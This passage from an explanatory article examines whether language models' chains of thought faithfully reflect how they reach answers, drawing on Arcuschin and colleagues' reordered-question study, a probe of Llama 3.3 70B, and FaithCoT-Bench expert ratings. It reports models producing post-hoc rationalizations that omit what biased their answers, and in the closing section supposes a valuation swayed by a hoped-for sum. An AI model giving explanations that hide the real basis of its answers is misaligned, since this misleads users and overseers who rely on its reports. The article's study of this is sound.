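The lowest rates are hard to interpret because some of the questions are ambiguous. One author checked a sample and judged that about 2% of the final pairs were still unclear, which would be nearly 100 pairs. Ambiguity could therefore explain many of DeepSeek-R1's roughly 18 unfaithful pairs, but it can't explain the roughly 650 for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's very low rate with a short thinking limit also reflects caution. On 27.1% of the questions, at least one of its ten responses gave no clear answer, compared with 6.5% under the long limit.

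Contradictory answers don't prove that the model chose an answer before finding reasons for it, because changing the order of a question might lead it to recall different facts and reason faithfully from them to a different answer. In a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, however, the models used the same facts and changed only the argument. A probe of Llama 3.3 70B's internal state before it began to reason also predicted about two-thirds of the variation in how often it said yes to different types of question. The order of the two names or a general lean towards one answer therefore seems to have influenced the answers somewhat, and the chains did not mention this.

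Arcuschin and colleagues did not test direct answering, so these rates can't show whether unfaithful pairs become rarer as the gain grows.

### What human judges found

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers both symbolic and factual questions, drawn from LogiQA, AQuA, TruthfulQA and a set of difficult biomedical problems. Two experts judged whether chains of thought from four models were faithful.

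| Final answer | Judged faithful | Judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 |

The experts judged 23% of the chains with correct answers to be unfaithful, and 52% of those with wrong answers. Chains for logic and mathematics were more often faithful than chains for factual and biomedical questions. Written steps help most with symbolic problems, so this is the pattern you would expect if chains are more faithful when the problem requires them.

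In mathematics, the more accurate model was not judged more faithful. Qwen2.5-7B got 88.6% of the AQuA questions right and Llama 3.1 8B got 75.3%, but the experts judged 26.0% of Qwen's chains unfaithful and 22.0% of Llama's. With about 100 questions per model, the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it doesn't show that Qwen was less faithful. Shen and colleagues also did not report the gain from chain-of-thought, and accuracy is a poor substitute for it.

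The experts could see only the text, and some of their labels seem to reflect how well a chain is written more than whether it is faithful. Skipped steps were the most common sign of unfaithfulness, making up about 24% of the signs they recorded. In one example, a model explained that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and concluded that it never stood for a phrase. The experts called this unfaithful because they thought the model had reversed its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the conclusion follows from that reasoning. The higher share of chains labelled faithful in mathematics could be partly because mathematical steps are easier to lay out clearly.

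### When to trust an explanation

A large gain is a good reason to take written calculations seriously, especially on problems like those in the benchmark. A reader can test whether the chain mattered for a particular question by asking the model for several answers without one. If these are usually wrong and the answers with a chain are usually right, the model needed the text. The written intermediate results are then a plausible source of the answer, and an error in one of them is a reason to doubt the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly recommend using chains of thought more to discount unreliable answers than to certify good ones.

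In mathematics, a reader can often trust the answer without knowing whether the chain is faithful. If valid steps lead from the question to the answer, the answer is right even if the model found it some other way. Faithfulness matters more when the reader wants to predict how the model will handle other questions, or when the conclusion rests on a judgment that the reader can't check.

The house valuation depends on such a judgment. Checking the multiplication would confirm the total but not the choice of price per square metre. A better test is to ask for the valuation again without mentioning the hoped-for sum. If the estimate consistently changes, the hoped-for sum influenced it, and the original chain left out part of the explanation, even if the model needed to write down its arithmetic.
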